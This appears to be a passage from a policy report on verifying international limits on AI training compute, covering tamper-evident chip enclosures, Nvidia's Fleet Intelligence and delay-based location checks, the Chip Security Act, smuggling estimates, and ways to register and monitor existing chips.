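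A state could also keep inspectors away, or report the opened GPUs as lost. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device regularly send a signal that all is well, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation. GPUs fail every day, so many signals will be missing for innocent reasons, and inspectors would need the right to quickly examine the GPUs that stopped signaling.

Even if inspectors discover tampering at their next visit, the state may already have trained a model. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of capacity, would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which a former US executive order required developers to report a model. Inspectors who came every three months might find the broken seals two months after training had finished. They could have the GPUs shut down, but the state would still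 have the model and could have copied it elsewhere. The interval between inspections therefore needs to be shorter than the time a serious violation takes, which falls as chips improve.

Tamper evidence deters a state that fears discovery. O'Gara and colleagues also describe "openly adversarial" settings, in which an attacker does not care who finds out. A state might reach that point if it thought one powerful model would be worth the sanctions. In that case, only an enclosure that disables the GPU when tampered with would help, but the state could have spent years learning to defeat it on a few GPUs before opening the rest all at once.

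### Chips that others can switch off

A stronger mechanism is also harder for a state to accept. Ansari points out that remote disablement would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over infrastructure that other countries depend on. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a reactor with the host state's consent, but it cannot shut it down. China's reaction to a suspected shutdown function in the H20 suggests that it would oppose an official one.

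FlexHEG's designers try to limit this power. They keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set off the destruction remotely. But they also consider making the processor block the GPU unless it receives a firmware update every few months. Whoever approves the updates could then stop the GPU by withholding one.

Petrie and Aarne propose requiring signatures from k of n parties, so that no single state decides. If k signatures are needed, it takes `n − k + 1` refusals to stop the chips:

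| Parties | Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 2 | 1 |
| Two rivals | 1 | 2 |
| Two rivals and a neutral party | 2 | 2 |
| Five states | 3 | 3 |

With only two rivals, requiring both signatures would let each shut down the other's data centres. Requiring only one would let each license its own chips, so the switch would restrain neither. A neutral party with the deciding vote would solve this, but Petrie and colleagues propose FlexHEG because they doubt that major powers could find a body they all trusted with that authority.

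Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Each side could also build one of two nested enclosures. This arrangement deals with hidden backdoors, since neither side has to trust the other's parts. But it worsens the sovereignty problem, because either side could stop a GPU by making its processor disagree on purpose.

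A device could instead guarantee a minimum level of performance that nobody can revoke. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could repair a security flaw in that guaranteed mode without the users' cooperation. A state would most easily accept a FlexHEG that only reports, in an enclosure that only shows whether someone has tampered with it. No foreign government could use it to stop a data centre, and if the reports revealed a violation, the other parties would have to respond by ordinary political means.

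## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that shows a data-centre operator which GPUs it has, how well they are running and whether their firmware is genuine. The software cannot switch the chips off. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that AI cloud companies (often called neoclouds) outside the United States must use it so that US officials can check where exported chips are. The same week, congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The act would require makers to track exported AI chips. Both measures are export controls, so they mainly guard against cheating by the chip's owner.

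### How Fleet Intelligence works

The operator installs an open-source agent on each server. Nvidia says the agent collects data on power, temperature and errors but cannot change the machine. Daily or on demand, the agent also runs an attestation check by collecting the GPU's signed measurements and sending them to Nvidia's attestation service. The operator sees a pass or a fail on a dashboard.

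Only Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation support this check. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 can run the agent without it, so an inspector can tell which Hopper GPUs are present only from software that the operator could alter. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the check works outside confidential mode on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so inspectors would not need to make operators turn that mode on just to identify their GPUs.

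The tool's handling of location is less convincing. Each server belongs to a "compute zone", and the operator's agent supplies the zone's name, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*, part of the user guide. Nothing in that step would stop an operator from giving a server in Shanghai a Malaysian zone name. The operator can also download the inventory as a CSV file, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Anyone can edit such a file, so an auditor should take the records directly from Nvidia's service.

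Nvidia has a better method for determining location. When first demonstrated, its location feature estimated a GPU's position from communication delays with servers that Nvidia ran, TRT World reported. But Nvidia has not explained exactly how auditors will verify location under the new requirement, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

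### What a signal delay proves

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, explains delay-based location in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the GPU a challenge, the GPU signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

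Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal has covered the distance d twice, so

`d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t`

A reply within one millisecond therefore puts the signer no more than about 100 km away. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the GPU is meant to be just across the border in Malaysia. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the signer within 1,000 km of Singapore. A GPU in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply.

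The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so it can make a GPU seem farther away but not nearer. A slow reply is weak evidence of distance, because a busy network or an indirect cable could also cause it. The GPU also needs time to sign its reply. If signing took 20 milliseconds and the verifier made no allowance for it, the verifier could conclude only that a GPU next to the landmark was within 2,000 km, roughly the distance from Singapore to China's Hainan island. Radio signals travel about 50% faster through air than light does through fibre, so a verifier worried about a state with its own microwave links should allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

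Landmarks have to be close to the data centres they check, especially near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there could rule out a location in China only if the reply came back within about 1.4 milliseconds.

The delay measures the distance to whatever holds the GPU's secret key. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to forward each challenge to a GPU in Shanghai, but the message would still travel to Shanghai and back. If the computer in Malaysia had the key, it could reply immediately, and the verifier would conclude that the GPU was in Malaysia. The method also fails if the landmark accepts a reply signed by the server's software instead of the GPU, or relies on the agent to do the timing, because the operator controls both the software and the agent.

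Stealing keys is less useful to a smuggler than to a state hiding GPUs in a declared data centre, because IOActive's method of reading a key destroys the chip the smuggler wants to sell. To sell a GPU in China while a computer in Malaysia keeps answering checks as if it were that GPU, the smuggler would have to copy the key without harming the GPU, or get it from somebody at the factory. It would usually be easier to avoid enrolling the GPU.

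### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia disclosed the tool in December 2025 as an optional update. TRT World reported that the location feature would come first to Blackwell and that Nvidia was exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations. In its announcement, Nvidia called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed" and denied that its GPUs contained tracking hardware or kill switches. China's regulator had questioned the company about such functions a few months earlier.

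Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, free, with attestation for Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not Hopper. In early November, Nvidia began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains, so Nvidia could withhold that access from companies that refused. It was unclear whether existing partners had to enrol.

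The November 30 announcement extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says it applies to "some" of them, while The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* mentions no exceptions. Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there. TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for companies that fail to comply.

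It is also unclear how much of the data Nvidia will see. *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, in Korea JoongAng Daily, quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the tool does not provide data directly to Nvidia and "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". But the agent sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, so the limit is presumably on who may look at the data. An effective requirement would have to let auditors see it without asking the operator each time.

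### How many GPUs it covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small part of what it has sold. A single planned system for the US Department of Energy will contain 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Nvidia, and the company's own cloud fleet has hundreds of thousands. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to each of two Gulf companies, or up to 70,000 in total (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

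Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under investigation, may have bought a comparable number. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to the company. The Next Web (2026) reports that servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs sold in China for about $1 million, nearly double the US list price. If a server with eight GPUs costs $550,000 at list price, $4.6 billion would buy about 67,000 GPUs. If all the money went on GPUs at $30,000 each, it would buy about 153,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had counted every one of its GPUs there.

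### Silent chips and unlisted chips

Smugglers have a strong reason to avoid Fleet Intelligence and law-abiding operators have little, so the GPUs that report are a poor sample of all exported GPUs. Even if all 100,000 were in the right place, we would still know almost nothing about the others. Jacobs made this objection to the optional version in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. The requirement reduces the problem for neoclouds but not for other operators.

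What silence means depends on whether the verifier expected a report:

| The GPU | What the verifier receives | What it can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled and in place | A signed reply after a short delay | The key is nearby |
| Enrolled, then moved and reconnected | A signed reply after a long delay | The GPU may have moved, or the network is slow |
| Enrolled, then disconnected | No reply, although one was due | The GPU has failed, gone offline or moved |
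| Never enrolled | No reply, and none was due | Nothing |

A GPU that stops responding gives inspectors a reason to visit, but they would have to distinguish theft from ordinary failure. If 5 percent of GPUs fail each year, a data centre with 10,000 would have about ten failures a week. A sudden loss of 1,000 would be obvious, but a thief who took ten a week would only double the apparent failure rate and would have about 500 after a year. Inspectors could catch this by asking to see the failed GPUs.

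A GPU that nobody enrolled triggers no alert, and much smuggling happens before a GPU reaches a data centre. Grunewald says smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. It would never have installed the agent, and the threat of losing Nvidia's approval would not deter it.

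Nvidia could flag some unlisted GPUs by setting a deadline for each GPU's first signed report, such as 60 days after delivery. It already has the public half of each GPU's identity key. If Nvidia and its resellers also recorded which buyer received each GPU, a missing report would be suspicious. The resellers' records would be essential because Nvidia often does not sell to the final user. Blackwell servers were reportedly found in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Registering chips already in use would be much harder.

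For enrolled GPUs, attestation can catch substitutions that inspectors would miss by counting machines. US prosecutors alleged in a March 2026 case that the defendants used replica servers to fool inspections, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A replica contains no key certified by Nvidia, so it cannot sign a challenge. Inspectors who had a list of GPU identities and asked every GPU to sign would have noticed the missing ones.

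### How much smuggling there is

The prosecutors allege that an intermediary in that case bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. At the two prices used above, $510 million buys between about 7,400 and 17,000 GPUs. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that capacity, together they could perform 10^26 operations, the former US reporting threshold, in roughly six to thirteen months. One successful smuggling operation could therefore matter for an agreement on large training runs.

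Wider estimates differ greatly. C4ADS traced only $13.4 million of GPUs moving along the routes it studied between 2022 and 2025. They were A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips, all from generations that Fleet Intelligence cannot attest. According to Transformer, the Financial Times found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites a much higher estimate from Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls. Culper alleges that China accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in the company's 2026 financial year, through illegal diversion and intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

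Nvidia has an interest in a low estimate of chip diversion. Infobae reported that in October 2026 the company called the diversion found by authorities and the media insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. But traced shipments set only a minimum. Estimates based on court cases and journalism seem more useful than either extreme, and they suggest a trade worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The price of B300 servers in China shows that controls have had some effect, since buyers would not pay double if they could easily get the chips elsewhere. That price also leaves a smuggler a margin of nearly $500,000 on each server.

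Location data would also miss remote access. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPUs would correctly report that they were in Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to restrict such access. Enforcing it depends on knowing who the customers are, and signal delays and firmware measurements don't reveal that.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access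 to AI chips*. An early draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill already contained the Act in November 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to include the Act in the final version. Eastland's sources said it had changed little in the negotiations. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

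The Act leaves the choice of technology open. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, lists three permitted methods: on-site inspections, sworn statements from companies, and a signal that the chip sends when it connects. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says that on-site audits would let owners keep some data centres offline for security. Sworn statements are much weaker, because a shell company that plans to disappear would readily sign one. The Commerce Department's rules will therefore matter as much as the Act.

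MIT Technology Review considers the signal the hardest method to evade. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that it was also the cheapest. Earlier IAPS estimates, reported by Transformer, make the claim about cost plausible. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25 to $125 per GPU if the system covered only 100,000 GPUs. A landmark can check every GPU in its area many times a day, whereas inspectors have to travel to each site.

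The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. In an earlier letter, it and other trade groups had asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. They had a reasonable point about scale, since a demonstration on a few H100s does not show how many false alarms poor networks in dozens of countries would cause. Critics also said that the Act's deadline of 180 days after enactment was too short, because major chip redesigns take two or three years.

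The objection about design time is weak for chips that already contain an identity key. Petrie makes this point in Transformer, based on Nvidia's documentation, and IAPS thought six months might be enough. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act who once designed chips as a physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Fleet Intelligence now shows that Nvidia can check identities on a large scale. Nvidia could answer the rest of the association's objection by publishing results from the delay measurements, including how often they place an honest customer's GPU in the wrong country.

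### Which chips each version would reach

The Act applies to chips sent abroad, so it would probably not cover those exported before its rules take effect. It could also miss servers that a smuggler buys inside the United States and ships out secretly, because the smuggler would not declare an export. If Nvidia put the mechanism in every GPU of a given model, those servers could report their location unless their new owner kept them offline.

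Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. The bill would revive part of Foster's original plan, which Reuters reported in 2025 would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up.

| Version | Chips it would reach | Chips it would miss |
|---|---|---|
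| Optional Fleet Intelligence | Those whose owners enrol, with signed identity only from Blackwell onwards | Those whose owners decline |
| Nvidia's requirement of November 2026 | GPUs at neoclouds outside the United States | GPUs with other owners or diverted before installation |
| Chip Security Act | Advanced AI chips exported under the new rules | Chips already abroad, secret exports and chips made by non-US companies |
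| Foster's licence plan | Chips built to require a licence, including smuggled ones | Existing chips and chips made by non-US companies |

A licence requirement would largely solve the selection problem for new chips, because a smuggled GPU would be useless without a licence. Under the Chip Security Act, officials could learn that a GPU was in China and still be unable to stop anyone using it. But a licence check would give smugglers a reason to attack the chip, and if the check depends on firmware, one flaw could unlock every GPU of that model. Foreign buyers who object to an American off-switch might also turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

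Nvidia could perhaps add a licence check to some existing GPUs through a firmware update. Honest owners might install it, but smugglers would keep the old firmware, so their GPUs would still work without a licence.

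## Chips made before any agreement

Rules for new chips do not cover chips already running in data centres. By late 2025, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the world's computing power from company accounts, analysts' figures and trade data. An international agreement would have to start with these existing chips, whose owners did not expect inspections when they bought them.

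### What exists and who owns it

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100, so one Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3. The figures are estimates, most of them uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they do not account for chips that owners have retired.

At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That puts the total at about 20 million. Google and four other American companies (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of it. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the shipments for the last quarter of that year:

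| Maker | H100-equivalents shipped, late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The stock has since grown a great deal. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity rose 2.6 times in a year. If quarterly shipments kept growing at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 2.5 times a year, the total was about 33 million by mid-2026 and will pass 50 million by the end of the year. Google's chips alone added 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

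The same page reports that 72 percent of the computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's exact total is much less certain. Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* cites Epoch AI figures showing that Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates those at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000.

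Other estimates are higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent counts of about 2.8 million, one based on supply and the other on what China's models need. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report on an IFP study, gives 4.6 million for 2026, including about 1 million rented from foreign clouds. These figures cover different dates and kinds of access, so they don't necessarily conflict. But the range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, and a verifier would need a much narrower one.

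### Which chips can attest

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can send signed reports in ordinary use. They made up about half of the world's peak computing power by mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of Epoch AI's data. If Nvidia still had about two-thirds of that computing power, its older GPUs made up roughly 16 percent and other makers' chips about a third.

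| Chips | Rough share, mid-2026 | What a verifier could get |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 50% | Signed reports now |
| Nvidia Hopper | Most of 16% | Signed reports in confidential mode; perhaps in normal mode after an update |
| Nvidia Ampere and older | The rest of that 16% | No trustworthy report |
| Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 34% | Whatever each maker's own root of trust supports |

Hopper GPUs such as the H100 already contain an identity key, so Nvidia might be able to extend signed checks to their normal mode. The older A100 has no such key. New software could make an A100 send a report, but the owner could copy any key that came with the software and sign false reports with it.

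Each of the other makers would need its own certificates, reference values and revocation service, and a verifier would have to assess each maker's separately. Gloria Z notes that Google and Apple mention protected areas on GPUs and TPUs in their designs for private AI services. But Google designs TPUs and runs most of them in its own data centres. If an inspector requested a report from one of these chips, the company under inspection would have made the chip, written its firmware and certified its key. Huawei is in the same position at its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips. The maker and owner of an Nvidia GPU in a Chinese data centre at least have different interests.

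### How much hidden computing power is too much

Gloria Z's example of a data centre that diverts 1 percent of its 10,000 GPUs can be turned into a general formula. Let N be the number of hidden GPUs, r the peak operations each performs per second, u the fraction of that peak they sustain, and X the number of operations an agreement forbids. The time needed, in days, is

`T = X / (N × r × u × 86,400)`

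Running constantly at a peak of 10^15 operations a second each, 100 GPUs would take 116 days to reach 10^24 operations. Real training runs do not sustain the peak, so the table assumes 40 percent of it throughout, which raises the time to 289 days.

| Hidden GPUs | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days |
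| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 660,000 | About 1 hour | 4 days |

The last row uses the median estimate of GPUs smuggled into China, treating each H100-equivalent as one GPU. The result is a theoretical minimum, since the GPUs belong to many buyers and nobody could easily link them all. However, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that separate groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. If slow connections cut their output to 10 percent of peak, twenty such groups would still reach 10^26 operations in 116 days.

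Solving the formula for N gives the largest hidden stock an agreement could tolerate. To reach 10^24 operations within a year, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, a state would need about 80 GPUs, which would fill ten ordinary servers and cost about $2.4 million. To reach 10^26, it would need about 8,000. The choice of threshold therefore largely determines whether any method of finding old chips can be good enough. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of unregistered computing power to remain, but think an agreement could still govern the most powerful models. That is reasonable for a limit of 10^26, but at 10^24 even a small remainder is enough for a violation.

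### Why a shrinking share can mislead

A hidden stock that nobody adds to becomes a smaller part of the total as companies build more chips. If U is the hidden stock, T₀ the total at the start and d the time the total takes to double, the hidden share after time t is

`s(t) = U / (T₀ × 2^(t/d))`

The table starts at the end of 2025 with 660,000 hidden H100-equivalents out of a total of 20 million. The total then doubles every nine months, which is close to the recent rate.

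| Years later | World total | Hidden share | Hidden stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 3.3% | 660,000 |
| 1.5 | 80 million | 0.8% | 660,000 |
| 3 | 320 million | 0.2% | 660,000 |
| 4.5 | 1.28 billion | 0.05% | 660,000 |

After four and a half years, the stock of older chips is still more than 80 times what a state would need to reach 10^26 operations in a year, even though its share of the total looks negligible. Wear would reduce the stock slowly. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, about 395,000 would still work after ten years. Better training methods would also let the same chips produce more capable models.

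Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Under that relative standard, a state with a million GPUs could hide just under 10,000 of them, but those GPUs would exceed MIRI's strict threshold in about three days.

The falling share of older chips in the total is reassuring if the main danger is a secret project overtaking everyone else, because a stock of old chips cannot keep up with new data centres. It is much less reassuring if any model above a certain level is dangerous. The share also falls only while the total grows, so an agreement that stopped chip production would remove this reassurance.

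### Building a register

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They rate a register of owners and locations as highly feasible and think it could be ready in under a year. This is plausible for new chips, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but investigators would have to reconstruct the register for old chips from records that companies kept for other purposes.

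To count the chips made before an agreement, inspectors could start with factory records. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and knows how many wafers it processed and how many working chips they yielded. Three companies supply most of the high-speed memory that goes into each package, so their deliveries provide a second count. Even so, a 1 percent error in a count of 20 million chips would leave 200,000 unaccounted for. Huawei's chips come from a separate manufacturing chain, so China would have to open those factories' records too.

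Nvidia's list of identity keys could show which Hopper and Blackwell GPUs exist, and sales records could show who first bought them, but those records often lead only to a reseller or a shell company. Sales records would also miss most of Google's TPUs, which never reach an outside buyer. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025 was between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. A rival relying on outside estimates could not rule out a hidden reserve of a million H100-equivalents, so Google would have to open its own records.

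Every state would then have a set period to declare its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would compare the declarations with the reconstructed register and visit a random sample of sites. Owners of smuggled GPUs would need an amnesty, since otherwise declaring their chips would mean admitting to a crime. The amnesty would have to cover only chips made before a fixed date, or it would encourage more smuggling.

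A state could also claim that missing chips were scrapped. If the register assigns it a million GPUs, it could declare 970,000 and report that the other 30,000 broke and went to recyclers. A 3 percent loss over several years is normal, and few recyclers would have kept proof. The inspectors could not disprove the claim, but accepting it would be risky because 30,000 GPUs could perform 10^26 operations in about three months.

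### Paying for old chips and searching for hidden ones

Buying chips back could persuade some owners to hand them over. At $30,000 each, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $20 billion, and in China buyers might have to match black-market prices. Baker and colleagues note that insecure AI chips may need to be replaced. Replacing all of Nvidia's pre-Blackwell GPUs would cost about $160 billion at the same price, although used GPUs should be worth less.

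Before destroying a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, inspectors should have it sign a fresh challenge so they can remove the right identity from the register. For older GPUs, they would have to rely on serial numbers. A buy-back works best on owners who want the money, so it would work less well on a state that has decided to keep a secret reserve.

The remaining way to find that reserve is intelligence work, for which Scher and Thiergart list informants, analysis of electricity grids and hacking. They think a search might find secret data centres with more than 50,000 chips, but would not rely on it. A chip draws about 1,000 watts, and the building around it roughly doubles that. A site with 50,000 chips would use about 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A site with 8,000 would use 16 megawatts, like many factories, and one with 80 would use 160 kilowatts, like a large shop. Ansari says that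 infrared images can reveal a data centre's heat, but a state could put a small one inside an existing industrial building.

Small sites also need fewer people. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblowing as one of the methods closest to ready, though they say its effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance per year of talking, a project with 200 staff would have an 87 percent chance of exposure within a year, while one with ten staff would have a chance below 10 percent.

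### Watching chips that cannot report

Once inspectors have found a chip, they can keep track of it without trusting its firmware. Scher and Thiergart propose moving AI chips into a few guarded buildings, where cameras and perimeter controls would stop anyone from removing them. Companies could still own the chips and use them over a network, as cloud customers do now. This would work even for an A100. It would be easiest where a few companies already own most of the chips, as in the United States, and hardest for states that do not want foreign cameras near military or commercial work.

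Guarding the chips does not reveal what they are computing. Firmware updates could add logging to some of them, but only the maker can sign the update and only the owner can install it. The logs would depend on the same roots of trust that a state might already have broken. Scher and Thiergart think the H100 is probably insecure against the most capable states.

Their alternative is to add a FlexHEG processor and enclosure to existing chips. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and that producing and fitting the devices would take about another year. That estimate now looks optimistic because the prototypes are still at an early stage. Baker and colleagues also think external devices could be fitted to existing chips, but they say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.

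Network taps would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the work the owner declared. Sensors could measure power use, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the measured total matched the declared work, the chips would have little capacity left for anything else. A power meter alone would not catch the diversion in Gloria Z's example, because a GPU uses similar amounts of power for permitted and forbidden training.

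The accounting has to be very precise because a site with 10,000 GPUs could break the 10^24 limit within a year using only 0.8 percent of its capacity. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody was trying to disguise the training in those tests.

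Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 GPUs might have fast links to one another and a very slow one to the outside. The slow link could still carry a model's text output. If the group produced 100,000 words or word fragments a second at four bytes each, it would send about 3 megabits a second. Training across groups would require far more data, because they would have to exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one uncompressed exchange over a 100-megabit-per-second link would take about four and a half hours.

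Developers can compress these updates and send them less often, so the limit would have to tighten as these methods improve. The limit also doesn't restrict training inside a single group. At 40 percent of capacity, 128 GPUs would take 62 years to reach 10^26 operations but 226 days to reach 10^24. Under MIRI's strict threshold, the groups would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would need to know what each one was computing.

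### Between one check and the next

Even if a GPU is registered and in the right building, its owner may run approved firmware only during checks. If the verifier asks for a report at nine every morning, the owner can restart the GPU with the approved version at half past eight and switch back at ten. Secure boot would not stop the owner from switching to an old signed version with a known flaw.

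Checks at random times are much harder to evade, provided the GPU has to answer faster than it can restart. A GPU that runs the wrong firmware half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten checks. If it does so only 1 percent of the time, the verifier needs 299 checks for a 95 percent chance of catching it, which takes twelve and a half days at one check an hour.

The owner could ignore an inconvenient challenge and blame a lost connection, so the verifier would have to track missed replies and inspect GPUs that missed too many. If the GPU measures its firmware only at start-up, even frequent checks will miss later changes in memory.

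Three of the layers that Baker and colleagues propose would produce evidence between checks:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logs made by the chip | Work that does not match the declaration | Altered firmware could falsify the logs |
| Taps on links between chips | Undeclared exchanges of data | Work that stays inside one chip |
| Power sensors and repeated work | Capacity that the declared work does not explain | Small diversions within the margin of error |

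The last two do not depend on the GPU's firmware, so they are more useful for old chips. They also address a problem that Gloria Z raises about confidential computing. A server's operator can start a second protected virtual machine beside the approved one, and neither can observe the other. The approved machine's reports would remain true while the second did forbidden work.

Gloria Z also suggests testing what is in a GPU's memory. If an operator declares that a GPU holds a particular model, the verifier asks for a quick calculation on randomly chosen parts of that model, with a deadline too short to fetch them from elsewhere. If the operator had removed a tenth of the model to make room for other work, a test of 50 random parts would miss the removal only about 0.5 percent of the time. But the deadline would have to be very tight, because a neighbouring GPU could supply missing parts over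 a fast link. The test also shows only what the memory holds at that moment, so the operator could load something else until the next test.

### How long secure chips would take

Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that can meter their own computation, and that the chips would need about 4 more years to become widespread enough. If a project started now, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart expect chips with better security to take at least two years to develop and more than a year after that to make up most of the world's computing power.

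Recent replacement rates support the faster estimate for the second stage. If every new chip were secure from a certain date and nobody retired the old ones, the secure share after time t would be `1 − 2^(−t/d)`, where d is the time it takes the total number of chips to double.

| Time since all new chips became secure | Secure share if the total doubles every 9 months | If it doubles every 2 years |
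|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 29% |
| 2 years | 84% | 50% |
| 4 years | 98% | 75% |

Nvidia released the B200, its first Blackwell chip, in 2024, and by mid-2026 the Blackwell family provided half of the world's peak computing power. Its successor, Rubin, has only just begun to ship, and Nvidia had recognised no sales of it by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI. However, Blackwell came from one company with a strong commercial reason to sell it quickly. A security requirement would also have to cover Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and each would need time to redesign its chips. Four years seems longer than necessary for chips that meet the requirement to provide most of the world's computing power, but about right for every maker to adopt it.

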